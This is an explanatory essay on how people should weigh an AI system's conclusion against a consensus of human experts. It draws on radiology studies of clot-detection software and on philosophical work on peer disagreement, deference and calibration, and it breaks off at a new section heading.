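# When an AI's conclusion contradicts the consensus of human experts

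## What does it mean for an AI to contradict the experts?

A treating physician reads a patient's CT scan as normal, but an AI system marks an abnormality in the same images. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) opens with this case, but the problem is more general. AI systems now produce diagnoses, forecasts, calculations and recommendations in fields where people used to rely only on trained specialists. Sometimes the system and the specialists give answers that cannot both be right, and someone has to decide what to believe and then what to do, usually without being able to work out the answer independently.

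Conflicts like the one in the CT case are routine in hospitals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies one hospital system that introduced AI software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The software and the radiologists agreed on 96.7% of scans. On 1.7%, the software flagged a clot that the radiologist did not diagnose, and on 1.6%, the radiologist diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged. With more than 60,000 scans, that comes to roughly a thousand conflicts in each direction. The radiologists could see the software's output before they signed their reports, so these conflicts remained after they had a chance to reconsider.

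Two doctors who disagree about a scan can compare their reasons, but the hospital's software gives a radiologist little to compare. It is a neural network, a program that learned to recognise clots from over 15,000 scans that experts had annotated, and it reaches its verdict through a long series of numerical operations that nobody can read as an argument. When it flags a clot, it displays the key image with a heat map over the suspicious region. The heat map shows the radiologist where to look again but not why the region counted as a clot, and it is not much use to a patient. When the software finds nothing, the radiologist sees a grey indicator.

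Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque when the person who must decide cannot follow its steps from input to output in time, a definition that Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) paraphrases from Humphreys. The post concedes that human minds are often opaque to each other in the same sense. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, likewise counts opacity among the features that AI systems share with human authorities. In medicine, the new difficulty is that physicians cannot check the AI's reasoning, just as patients could never really check a physician's.

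Deciding what to believe is also different from deciding what to do. Frances and Matheson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), describe a doctor whose colleagues regard surgery and medication as equally good for a patient. She can suspend judgement about which is better, but she cannot avoid choosing, because each day she spends thinking is a day without surgery. Likewise, the physician in the CT case may leave open whether there is a clot, but the patient still either goes home or stays. Since an untreated embolism kills more than 30% of patients, a physician can think a clot unlikely and still be right to order another test.

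### Four kinds of conflict

In the CT scan case, the AI and the experts disagree about whether the patient has a clot now. Further tests can provide evidence today.

Disagreements about forecasts are harder to settle. Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes a 68-year-old whose symptoms fit either a severe heart condition or a less urgent stomach complaint. The physician suspects the stomach and recommends outpatient follow-up, but the AI system gives a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends immediate admission. Nobody can check that forecast when the decision is made. Even afterwards, one outcome proves little, because an event with a probability of 70% fails to occur three times in ten, and because treatment may have prevented it. Only a long run of forecasts shows who forecasts well. The physician's and the AI's conclusions also conflict on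 a present fact (what is causing the symptoms) and on an action (whether to admit the patient), and the physician could accept the AI's probability and still reject its advice.

People can in principle check every step of a proof or calculation. If an AI and a pharmacist compute different doses from the same formula and body weight, a third person can redo the calculation, and then neither side's reputation matters. But a proof may be too long for anyone to check before the decision is due. Until someone has checked it, the decision-maker must judge how reliable the source is.

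Disagreements about what to do involve values as well as facts. In a hypothetical case from Pozzi and colleagues, a 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease has a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the experienced Dr. Parker recommends close monitoring without treatment. The existence of the clot is not in dispute. The two recommendations may rest on different evidence, since Parker has talked to the patient, who is afraid of bleeding after earlier bad experiences. They may also give the same evidence different weight, or rank the possible harms differently: the AI's recommendation guards against the clot and Parker's against a haemorrhage, so both are cautious. More data about clots would not show which harm this patient should prefer to risk. A short course of the drug would be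 a possible compromise, whereas no compromise is possible over whether a clot exists. Who may overrule whom depends partly on professional rules and legal responsibility, so accuracy alone cannot settle it.

### One expert, a consensus, and an open question

An expert consensus is the conclusion that the large majority of qualified specialists in a field accept, so an AI can disagree with one physician without contradicting the consensus. One radiologist's reading is a fairly unreliable sign of what that majority would conclude. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the software flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. When one radiologist rejects a flag, another might well have accepted it.

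Pozzi and colleagues examine an argument by Grote and Berens that deferring to a diagnostic algorithm can be reasonable because its training has probably drawn on the opinions of several expert clinicians. This is a fair argument for favouring the algorithm over a lone dissenting doctor, but it counts against the algorithm when nearly all specialists disagree with it. Such an algorithm was trained to match specialists' judgement, so a departure from what they would all say is an error by that standard. A system trained on outcomes, such as which patients later had a heart attack, can contradict the specialists without making an error by the standard it was trained on.

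An outsider first has to find out what the consensus is, which requires knowing who counts as qualified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists five kinds of evidence that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed for judging this: the arguments the rival experts offer, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and past track record. At least track record can be used to judge software as readily as people.

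Sometimes there is no consensus to contradict. In the case of Parker's patient, the evidence on treating small clots is mixed, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the physician. An AI that recommends blood thinners there contradicts Parker, but people can accept its advice without supposing that a whole field is wrong. If specialists agree that the evidence does not yet settle a question, however, a confident answer in either direction does contradict them.

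### Credence, base rate, calibration and reference standard

A verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" doesn't show how sure anyone is, and the hospital's software reported only a yes or a no. A credence is how likely a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A physician who calls the scan normal may have a credence of 0.05 that there is a clot, or of 0.4, and a physician at 0.4 is much closer to the AI than one at 0.05. A reader with a credence of 0.55 might give the same verdict as a reader at 0.95 and the opposite verdict from a reader at 0.45, whose credence is much closer.

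A base rate is how common something is in the relevant class of cases before anyone considers the details of this one. In the hospital system, radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.2% of the scans. Suppose that 102 of every 1,000 patients really have one. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite pooled research figures according to which AI systems detect 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of the scans without one. Such a system would flag about 90 of the 102 patients with a clot, and also about 126 of the 898 without, so that a flag would be wrong more often than right. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had a clot, the same error rates would give about 9 correct flags and 139 false ones. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* gives the reason: most diseases are uncommon, so any test meets large numbers of healthy people and has many opportunities for a false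 alarm. (The hospital's own software flagged 10.66% of scans, about half of what the pooled figures imply, so its false alarms were evidently rarer.)

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims made at that confidence are true. If a system assigns a 0.8 probability of a clot to each of 100 scans, and about 80 of those patients have one, it is well calibrated at that level. But a system can be well calibrated without being useful. A program that printed "0.102" for every scan would be almost perfectly calibrated for a population in which 10.2% have clots, but it would not help with any particular patient.

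All these measurements depend on someone knowing the right answer. The reference standard is whatever investigators treat as the correct answer when they measure accuracy, such as a biopsy when the question is whether a lump is cancerous. The choice of standard can decide the result in advance. The 10.2% above comes from the radiologists' own reports, and an investigator who used those reports as the reference standard would find the AI wrong in every disagreement. Later scans are a more independent check, though still a poor one. Among patients who came back within 30 days after a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the software had found none, radiologist and software agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been mistaken, or the clot may have dissolved under treatment.

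### Whether an AI can disagree at all

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, two individuals disagree about a proposition when they take different attitudes to it, for example when one believes it and the other disbelieves it or suspends judgement. By this definition, software without beliefs could not disagree with anyone. Some philosophers, including Shemmer (2021) in *Disagreement without belief* and Kürthy et al. in *It's common sense you don't need to believe to disagree*, deny that disagreement requires belief. Pozzi and colleagues use "disagreement" for any case in which an AI system's output diverges from the clinician's preferred course of action, without implying that the system is an agent.

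There is now some evidence on whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, act as if they have beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, including screening for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. It did so well for highly capable models, and in the best of them, one plainly stated probability carried over 90% of the predictive power. Weaker models were less coherent and often changed their decisions when the same problem was presented as a bet. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that they amount to belief.

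When the researchers had two of the models reason several times about the same case, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to produce. A single answer from a chatbot is therefore an uncertain guide to what the same model would answer next time, so it is worth asking more than once before claiming that the AI contradicts the experts.

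*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) goes much further than the sceptic about belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words get their meaning partly from what a speaker intends, and that language models intend nothing. On their view, when a model prints "a bat is stuck in the window", there is no fact about whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and readers supply the meaning themselves. Yet they accept that people can gain knowledge from such outputs, which is what matters to someone making a decision. Two thermometers that show 72 and 75 degrees have no opinions, but anyone who needs the temperature still has to resolve the discrepancy. For the purposes of a decision, an AI output conflicts with an expert consensus if the output, as its users read it, and the claim that the experts accept cannot both be true.

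Whether an AI counts as an expert is a separate dispute. *Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) argues that it doesn't, because expertise requires understanding. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) suggests that an AI could be both a scientific instrument and an expert. People could trust an AI because of its record, as they trust a thermometer, without calling it an expert.

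Philosophers have mostly studied how far a conflict should change anyone's mind when it is between people, especially between epistemic peers, who are equally likely to be right about the question. On the conciliatory view, learning that a peer disagrees should move your credence towards theirs, while on the steadfast view you may sometimes keep your credence unchanged.

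## What should people do when an equally qualified person disagrees?

A standard example for testing the conciliatory and steadfast views is splitting a restaurant bill. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. You do the sum in your head and get $43 each, while one of your friends gets $45. You have both done this many times, and when your answers differed, you were right as often as your friend was. Neither of you is unusually tired or unusually confident tonight, and neither has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that you should lose confidence in $43 and gain confidence in $45 until you find them about equally likely.

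Christensen then changes only your friend's answer, to $450 each, which is more than the whole bill. He thinks you can keep almost all of your confidence in this version. Your friend's track record is the same in both versions, so a theory of disagreement has to explain why you should give her answer about half of your credence in the first and almost none in the second.

### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

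Suppose you calculate that each share of a bill is $43 and your friend gets $45. Christensen offers two admittedly rough principles that stop you from dismissing her answer on the grounds that the correct share is $43, an argument she could equally use against you. Under the first, the independence principle, you should assess the possible explanations of the disagreement independently of your own reasoning on the disputed matter. Under the second, you should move your belief towards hers to the extent that your own error then explains the disagreement as well as her error would. You may still discount the sums of a child who is just learning arithmetic, or a parent's opinion that her son is the best violinist in his school, because what you know about children and proud parents doesn't depend on your view of this bill or this violinist.

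Christensen argues that the principle lets you dismiss your friend's answer of $450. It may seem not to, because your reason for thinking that your friend has made a mistake is also your reason for rejecting $450, namely that a share can't be larger than the bill. But Christensen holds that you are relying on a fact about methods. Comparing an answer with the total is much less error-prone than mental arithmetic, and your friend has evidently not done it. If you had arrived at $450 yourself, the same comparison would have made you discard it.

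Being very confident would not be enough to justify keeping your view. Christensen describes a lottery with a million tickets, in which each ticket carries three six-digit numbers and their sum is the entry. You add up the numbers on your friend's ticket, compare the sum with the winning number in the newspaper and find no match. She adds them up and tells you that she has won. You started out 99.9999% sure that the ticket had lost, but Christensen thinks your confidence should now fall a lot.

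Suppose, for illustration, that each of you gets such a sum wrong once in 100 times, and that a wrong sum gives the winning number once in a million. Either the ticket won and you made a mistake (1/1,000,000 × 1/100 × 99/100), or it lost and your friend made a mistake that happened to give the winning number (approximately 99/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000,000). These are equally likely, so your credence that the ticket won should be about 0.5. The long odds against winning cancel out because your friend's mistake would require a coincidence as unlikely as a win.

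### The equal weight view

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, turns the same idea into an exact rule, the equal weight view. When you learn that someone disagrees with you, your credence in your own answer should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to being the one who is right, if the two of you disagreed in the circumstances you now know about. "Beforehand" means before you thought the question through and learned the other person's answer. If you thought it through years before you met her, you have to set that reasoning aside when you judge how reliable she is. The circumstances include how much coffee each of you has drunk, how confident you both are and how absurd you find each other's answers. They don't include the detailed steps of your reasoning, since you would then be judging the disputed question again. If you expect the other person to be right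 more often than you, her answer gets more than half the weight.

Suppose you and your friend have disagreed about 100 bills. In 80 of them, both answers looked plausible, and each of you was right 40 times. In ten, her answer seemed absurd to you, and you were right nine times. In the other ten, your answer seemed absurd to her, and she was right nine times. Each of you was right 50 times overall, so you are peers. If she now says $45, which looks plausible, your credence that you are right should be 0.5. If she says $450, which looks absurd, it should be 0.9. Elga adds that if each of you finds the other's answer insane, and each has been right in half of such cases, your credence should again be 0.5.

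Elga's main argument for the rule is that without it, people could conclude that they are better judges than their peers just by comparing answers. Suppose you and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch a long series of horse races and each write down who won. Nobody tells you the official results. If you were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right whenever your lists differed, then after 100 disagreements you would expect to have been right in about 70 and your friend in about 30. You would be almost certain that you were the better judge, even though you had only compared your list with hers. Elga considers this "bootstrapping" absurd, even if you really did judge the races better.

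### Letting the evidence count

Steadfast philosophers object that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence that the disagreement is about. In 2005 Thomas Kelly argued that what two peers should believe after a disagreement typically depends on which of them judged the shared evidence correctly. On his view, if $43 is right, you may keep your answer and your friend should change hers. Christensen replies that you could then ignore 17 fellow diners who all got $45, even if they were expert calculators. He thinks this would be grossly irrational even if $43 were right.

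In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly gives up part of the earlier position. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to colleagues one at a time, each of whom independently declares it unsound. The colleagues are wrong, but the mathematician should still lose confidence, because their verdicts are evidence of a mistake. Even the first colleague's verdict should count for something. On Kelly's total evidence view, what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and the evidence from other people's judgements, and which counts for more varies from case to case.

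Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence stop mattering. Suppose you have a credence of 0.2 in a hypothesis, an equally able colleague has 0.8, and the evidence you share supports 0.2. If you split the difference, you both end up at 0.5, and you would have ended up there whatever the evidence had been. Or suppose the evidence supports only 0.3, but you have both misread it, and one of you is at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. After averaging, you would both be at 0.8 and supposedly reasonable, though you have only discovered that you share a mistake. Elga denies that the equal weight view is in general a rule for averaging credences, so it need not produce exactly these figures. But Elga does want you to set aside your own reading of the evidence, which is what Kelly objects to.

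Kelly's view handles the $450 case easily, because you know the total, and this evidence is so strong that your friend's answer hardly counts. The $45 case is harder. In a similar case of Kelly's, someone reads out ten three-digit numbers while you and a friend add them in your heads, and your totals are 5,863 and 5,883. Neither of you remembers the individual numbers, so the two totals are the only evidence left, and Kelly agrees that you should split the difference. If you went through the written list together and still disagreed, Kelly thinks that whoever had added correctly could be fairly confident. The restaurant case lies somewhere between these two because everyone can see the bill, and Kelly admits that it is often unclear how the total evidence view applies to calculations.

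Kelly also rejects the assumption behind the horse races, that the total evidence view entitles you to 70% confidence, or any other fixed figure, whenever someone disagrees with you. Sometimes a run of disagreements shows that a person is a worse judge than you thought. If a member of your seminar keeps defending views with arguments that really are flimsy, you may reasonably stop regarding that person as your equal. Kelly concedes that the situation might look the same to you if the arguments had merits you were too dogmatic to see.

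This concession weakens the view as a guide to action. Christensen describes a doctor who works out a dose and then learns that she has been under the influence of a drug that makes 99% of people botch such tasks. She may be in the other 1%, but she can't tell, so she still has to ask someone else to check the dose. Kelly answers that a person who recognises what the evidence supports is better justified in trusting that judgement than a person who only seems to recognise it. That may well be true, but to act on "stand firm if you have judged correctly", people first have to know which of these two positions they are in.

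Another defence of standing firm is that both sides may be reasonable. Christensen imagines two doctors who agree on all the data about a patient. One is 65% confident in the simpler of two theories, and the other is 65% confident in the theory that fits the data slightly better. Perhaps neither has made a mistake. But if the simpler theory calls for an excruciatingly painful treatment, the first doctor could hardly order it while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's estimate just as well. Kelly argues that the equal weight view requires the very strong assumption that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence. Christensen also used to see a close connection between that view and that assumption, but he says in an interview with 3:16 that he now regards them as largely separate issues.

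### Confidence, personal information and numbers

Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, argues that whether disagreement gives you reason to revise a belief depends on how much justified confidence you have in that belief and on what you know about your own situation, which she calls personal information. For example, you know that you are sober, sincere and paying attention, but you can't be quite as sure that the other person is.

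Lackey's view gives the expected answers in the bill cases. You are justifiably extremely confident that no share exceeds the total, so if your friend insists on $450, she is probably joking or not thinking straight. With $45 you have the same personal information, but you were only moderately confident in your mental sum, and an ordinary slip by either of you would explain the disagreement. Christensen's lottery case is harder for Lackey because you were justifiably extremely confident that the ticket had lost, yet you still can't dismiss your friend. Lackey would have to say that your confidence in the addition is what matters there. Besong objects that Lackey's view gives the wrong verdict in some cases and that the replies available to its defenders fail.

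An expert consensus involves many people, and both camps have trouble explaining how much the number of people on each side should matter. Lackey (2010), in *What should we do when we disagree?*, argues that steadfast philosophers can't explain why a large number of independent dissenters should eventually change your mind. She thinks conciliatory philosophers give a lone dissenter too much weight when many other peers agree with you. Elga and Kelly do agree about large majorities. Elga thinks that if 99 people you consider your equals in arithmetic all get the same answer and you get a different one, you should become extremely confident in theirs. Kelly accepts that the opinions of enough peers can overwhelm the original evidence, as long as the peers judged independently.

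People in a majority often haven't reached their conclusion separately. Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic truths (roughly, those that are true because of what they mean) and synthetic ones, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. If students believe what their teachers believe, a hundred students add little to the evidence that the teachers' opinions already provide. Anyone who appeals to the size of a majority therefore needs to know how many of its members reached the conclusion separately.

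### What conciliation costs

Able and well-informed people often disagree about politics, morality and philosophy, so a conciliatory person might end up with no firm opinions on these subjects. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness. He replies that people rarely regard their opponents on such questions as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants and how important rights are in ethics. When Ann sets aside only her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. It seems fair for Ann to set aside the related questions too, since Beth disputes them all, but Elga argues that this would remove so much of Ann's outlook that she would have no definite opinion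 of Beth's reliability, and the equal weight view would yield no answer.

This lets Ann keep her convictions, but Beth can discount Ann in the same way. Each of them would then be relying on views that the other disputes, which is what conciliatory philosophers criticise steadfast ones for doing. Kelly points out that the order of discovery would also matter. If Ann had first learned about the many moral questions on which she and Beth agree, she would have accepted Beth as a peer, and she would have had to give way when she later learned about their disagreements.

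Christensen is readier to accept the loss of confidence. Peers seldom disagree about large parts of mathematics, science and everyday life. Where they disagree a lot, the evidence is usually thin or people are bad at judging it, and Christensen thinks they should then be less confident in their opinions. He concedes that research may go better when investigators have more faith in their own theories than the evidence warrants, but this doesn't make their faith rational. Kelly doesn't count the loss of confidence against the equal weight view either, because he too finds it plausible that many people are overconfident about controversial questions.

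Conciliation also seems to refute itself, since philosophers who know all the arguments disagree about it. In the version in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, a conciliationist who meets a committed steadfast philosopher should stop being a conciliationist. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* points out that anyone who accepts Elga's rule can't reply that Kelly must be a bad judge of this question because he gets it wrong.

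Christensen applies the conciliatory principle to himself. If half of the peers who carefully read his paper remained unconvinced, and he had no independent reason to think that they, rather than he, had missed something, he should become less confident of its conclusions. This is uncomfortable but not contradictory, because a principle can be true even if nobody is entitled to be sure of it. Bogardus (2009) offers a more ambitious reply, which distinguishes between knowledge from reports and knowledge by direct acquaintance. But steadfast philosophers could claim direct acquaintance with the truth of the opposite view. A defender could also exempt the principle from its own demands, but would then have to explain why this philosophical question deserves special treatment.

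So conciliationists probably shouldn't be certain of their own view, though this makes little difference in the restaurant case, where the rival theories have nearly the same implications. Their implications differ when people can examine the evidence for themselves and think they have judged it better than the other side. The situation is simpler for someone who can't examine the evidence. Kelly accepts that if an outsider knows only that two equally well-informed people have credences of 0.8 and 0.2, and has no other evidence, then 0.5 is at least as reasonable as any other credence. Patients whose doctors disagree are often in roughly that position, and they need some independent reason to think one doctor is the better judge of the question before they lean either way.

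## What changes when the other side is an AI that may know better?

In the restaurant case your friend is your equal, but Elga's rule also applies when she isn't. Elga counts an adviser as your superior if you think she is more than 50% likely to be right when the two of you disagree. Suppose a radiologist and a program have disagreed about 100 scans, and later tests showed that the program was right on 80 of them and the radiologist on the other 20. The next time they disagree, if nothing sets the scan apart from the others, she should be only 20% confident in her own reading, even if she was 95% sure before she saw the program's output.

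Philosophers usually consider a disagreement easy to resolve when one side is better placed to judge. According to Syndicate's symposium introduction, whoever is in the worse position has a reason to adopt the other side's view, or at least to become much less confident. But Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If your weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5% but doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds, you should consider what she would think if she knew. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you can't be certain that you are good at picking advisers.

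The calculation is simple once you know that the program is right in 80 of 100 disagreements. Elga offers no general method for finding such a figure, because he considers how to rate an adviser a huge and difficult question with different answers in different fields.

### People as thermometers

Elga's rule treats both the radiologist and the program as instruments with known error rates. White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) examines this approach. You treat someone as a thermometer when you use her beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. If you should treat yourself this way too, you can't reasonably trust your own convictions over hers unless you already have reason to think you are more likely to be right. The forum post *Navigating disagreement* describes a game show in which five contestants each draw a thermometer at random from a box and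 guess the temperature of a bucket of water. If your thermometer differs from the other four, you have no reason to believe it just because you are the one holding it. White suggests, on probabilistic grounds, that our predicament may be less bad than this makes it seem.

Few people would mind treating a program as an instrument, but treating yourself as one is controversial. In *Not just a truthometer* (2010), Enoch argues that we cannot and should not regard ourselves as mere devices with a certain probability of tracking the truth, and that this picture of ourselves is the main motivation for the equal weight view.

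In *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*, Lee reconstructs Enoch's argument using a chocolate mousse. Lee thinks the mousse contains Guanaja chocolate, while Solomon, an equally good judge, thinks it contains Caraïbe. Lee has to rely on his own senses and reasoning to judge anything, including how reliable Solomon is. His evidence about Solomon therefore consists largely of how often Solomon has seemed right to him. By that measure Solomon has just made a mistake, and Lee should now trust him less. Enoch accepts that Solomon also thinks Lee is wrong, but doesn't think this makes their positions symmetrical from Lee's point of view. Lee's reason for trusting Solomon less is that Solomon denies that the mousse contains Guanaja when, as Lee sees it, it does. The mere fact that their beliefs differ would count equally against both of them.

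The philosopher Peter objects that the mistake may be Lee's. Lee agrees, and adds that he can see this from his own point of view, since he knows that he is fallible and that Solomon thinks he is wrong. He concludes that Enoch's argument works only for the very few people who don't recognise these things.

Enoch is still right that nobody can step outside their own judgement altogether. But when a radiologist looks up the results of later tests, she relies on her ability to read a test report, not her disputed ability to read scans. If such results exist, she can learn that the program reads scans better than she does. If they don't, she is in the same position as Lee with the mousse.

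### Knowingly disagreeing with superiors

Frances (2010), in *The Reflective Epistemic Renegade*, asks whether you can reasonably keep a belief while admitting that the people who reject it are your superiors on the subject. He calls someone who does this a reflective epistemic renegade. His example is his disagreement with the philosopher David Lewis, who he says knew far more about metaphysics and had thought much harder about it.

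A superior in Frances's sense is better informed and more intelligent than you, at least as careful, and no more biased. They have also studied the question longer and in more depth, and have evaluated all your significant evidence. Frances adds that such a person need not be more reliable than you, while Elga's definition requires only greater reliability. A program that reads scans may be right more often than a radiologist even though it has never talked to a patient or seen a medical history. It would then be her superior by Elga's definition but not by Frances's.

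Frances thinks that renegades are usually at fault, though he compares the offence to denting a parked car in the snow and driving away. In his most extreme case, someone accepts a philosophical claim and then sees a poll in which 98 of 100 people they acknowledge as superiors reject it. Frances thinks it would be foolish to keep the belief, even if their reasoning was flawless, because the poll is strong evidence that strong evidence exists against it. His argument applies only partly to an AI. Specialists who reject a claim have presumably found reasons against it. When a program with a good record flags a scan for a clot, something in the image probably indicates one, but it could be a feature that no specialist would recognise as a reason.

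Frances allows that renegades may be blameless in four kinds of case, and three of them offer little help against an AI:

- **An undefended assumption.** Your superior's whole case may rest on an assumption that he admits he can't defend. To use this excuse against an AI, you would have to trace its reasoning.
- **Extreme reliability.** If you have done a long division carefully on paper, you can be surer that you are sober and alert than that your friend is. But software doesn't drink or get tired.
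- **A slip by the superior.** You may suppose that your superior has made a mistake this time, as long as you haven't considered what would follow if you always supposed so. A radiologist might reasonably think this about one flag. If she thinks it about 50, she no longer regards the program as her superior.

In the remaining case, the superiors who agree with you outnumber those who don't by, say, ten to one. A patient who sides with the specialists against an AI is in this position. Frances's later essay *Philosophical Renegades*, which finds major flaws in the first, gives a similar example. A couple of astronomers believe that Jupiter has over 200 moons, while many others, who know the outliers' reasoning and evidence, put the number below ten. Perhaps you may side with the majority even though the outliers know much more astronomy than you.

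This is less reassuring when the outliers are replaced by an AI. The other astronomers have examined the outliers' reasoning and rejected it, but specialists often can't examine an AI's reasoning. Frances also says the excuse no longer applies if you know that the few are far better judges than the many, and the AI's defenders are likely to claim this.

### Recognising a superior

Elga's bootstrapping argument applies whether you favor the AI or yourself. Until someone has checked the answers, you can't show that either of you is more reliable by assuming that one of you was right in most of your disagreements.

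We can judge people's expertise by other signs. Frances regards the philosopher David Chalmers as his superior on consciousness because of how Chalmers frames the issues, how illuminating his arguments are and where he publishes. A program that only classifies images has no arguments to assess. Mishra argues in *Black-box AI in Medicine* that a doctor doesn't need to know why a model made its recommendation to know whether to defer to it. Some of the most popular explanation methods wouldn't settle whether to defer anyway, because they use a second model to estimate how the first one reached its output.

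Many people simply assume that the AI knows better. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites research by Kapania et al., who found that users in India often treat AI judgements as correct whatever the stakes. It also cites an experiment by Klingbeil et al., in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

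An AI may be better than a human expert on one kind of question and worse on another. Suppose ten of the radiologist's 100 disagreements with the program involved patients with metal implants, and the program was right in only two of those. Her credence in her own reading should be 0.8 for a patient with an implant and about 0.13 for anyone else, because the program was right in 78 of the other 90 cases. But she can make this adjustment only if she notices that implants make a difference. A heart specialist will usually say that a skin rash is outside her field, whereas a program built to find clots may give a result for any image it accepts.

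When an AI contradicts a whole field, the question may lie outside the range of questions on which its track record is based. Elga would believe a forecaster who was confident that it would snow tomorrow, but would think her crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants. But anyone who dismisses every surprising output will dismiss the AI's discoveries along with its malfunctions.

People also judge one another by signs of doubt. Lange argues that AI systems lack such signs, because they don't hesitate, doubt themselves or reason in a way that users can follow. Suppose a colleague is right in 90% of your disagreements when she is firm and in 50% when she hesitates. Elga's rule tells you to treat these cases differently, but you couldn't if she only answered yes or no. Lange's claim is too general, since some programs report probabilities and chatbots often express doubt. But such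 expressions help only if someone has checked that the system is wrong more often when it sounds unsure.

### Copies and groups

Frances imagines that you have three superiors on some question, two who agree with you and one who doesn't. The one who disagrees then makes 97 perfect clones of himself. You now have 98 superiors against you, but no more evidence against your view than before.

A program that runs in 1,000 hospitals still gives only one opinion on a given scan. If two identical copies perform the same calculation on that scan, they will give the same verdict whether it is right or wrong, so the second copy adds no evidence. A chatbot's answers can vary, but they all come from the same training, so they are not fully independent.

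On the human side, numbers can matter a great deal. Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely at the outset. Suppose an AI answers such questions correctly 95% of the time, each specialist does so 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. If one specialist disagrees with the AI, the probability that the specialist is right is

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17.

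If two specialists agree with each other and disagree with the AI, the probability that they are right is about 0.46. With three it is 0.77, and with ten it is over 0.9999. So an AI can be a better judge than any single specialist in a field and still be more likely to be wrong than right when three of them agree with each other and contradict it.

This depends heavily on how independent the specialists are. If all ten learned the same rule from the same textbook and always make the same mistakes, they count as one specialist, and the probability falls back to 0.17. In a real consensus, the specialists are partly independent, and an outsider will often find it hard to tell how much.

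### Lange's four conditions

On one view, which Zagzebski developed from Joseph Raz's work and which *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) discusses, an authority's testimony should replace your own evidence. Lange rejects this for AI and proposes that you treat an AI's output as one reason among others. If a system has a well-established advantage over you, you should normally defer to it, but you should withhold or reconsider your deference under any of four conditions:

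1. The claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
4. You have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The fourth condition covers cases like the secret cloud-seeding. Lange suggests either giving the AI the missing information and asking again, or weighing your own reasons against its conclusion. You can easily tell a chatbot something new about a patient, but you can't tell a program that accepts only images.

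Lange's general idea is in some tension with the rule. If an AI's output is only one reason among others, your own reasons should always count for something. But under the rule, you should defer when none of the four conditions holds, and your reasons then don't affect your conclusion. In practice, this is close to the view Lange rejects, with exceptions added. Lange could reply that you still have to think about the case to notice when an exception applies. He counts this as an advantage because specialists who keep thinking are less likely to lose their skills.

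Lange concedes that few current systems will easily qualify for deference. They would need sustained accuracy, continuing reliability checks and a way for users to tell when one of the conditions holds. He thinks narrowly focused medical imaging systems can come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation.

The third condition, that no comparably reliable authority disagrees, is hard to meet when an AI contradicts a consensus. Specialists who reached their conclusions separately may together be at least as reliable as an AI that outperforms each of them, and in that case you couldn't defer to the AI. Unless the AI was much better than the specialists or they largely made the same errors, you could accept its judgment over one doctor's but never over that of nearly all of them.

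If the same rule governs deference to AIs and to people, you should defer to neither the AI nor the specialists, because each is an authority that a comparably reliable source disagrees with. But while the question is open, doctors usually keep following the existing guidelines, which reflect the consensus. So in practice the rule would mean sticking with the consensus, even though Lange's default is to defer to the AI.

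Lange's rule looks better if "comparably reliable" means reliable in disputes of the kind at hand. If the AI has been right in 80 of 100 earlier conflicts with the consensus, the consensus is not comparably reliable in such conflicts, and the third condition doesn't apply. This reading brings the rule close to Elga's, but it requires a record of the AI's conflicts with the consensus itself. A record of its conflicts with individual doctors isn't enough, because an AI that is usually right when it disagrees with one specialist may usually be wrong when it disagrees with three who share a view.

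## Why does overall accuracy not tell us who is right in a disagreement?

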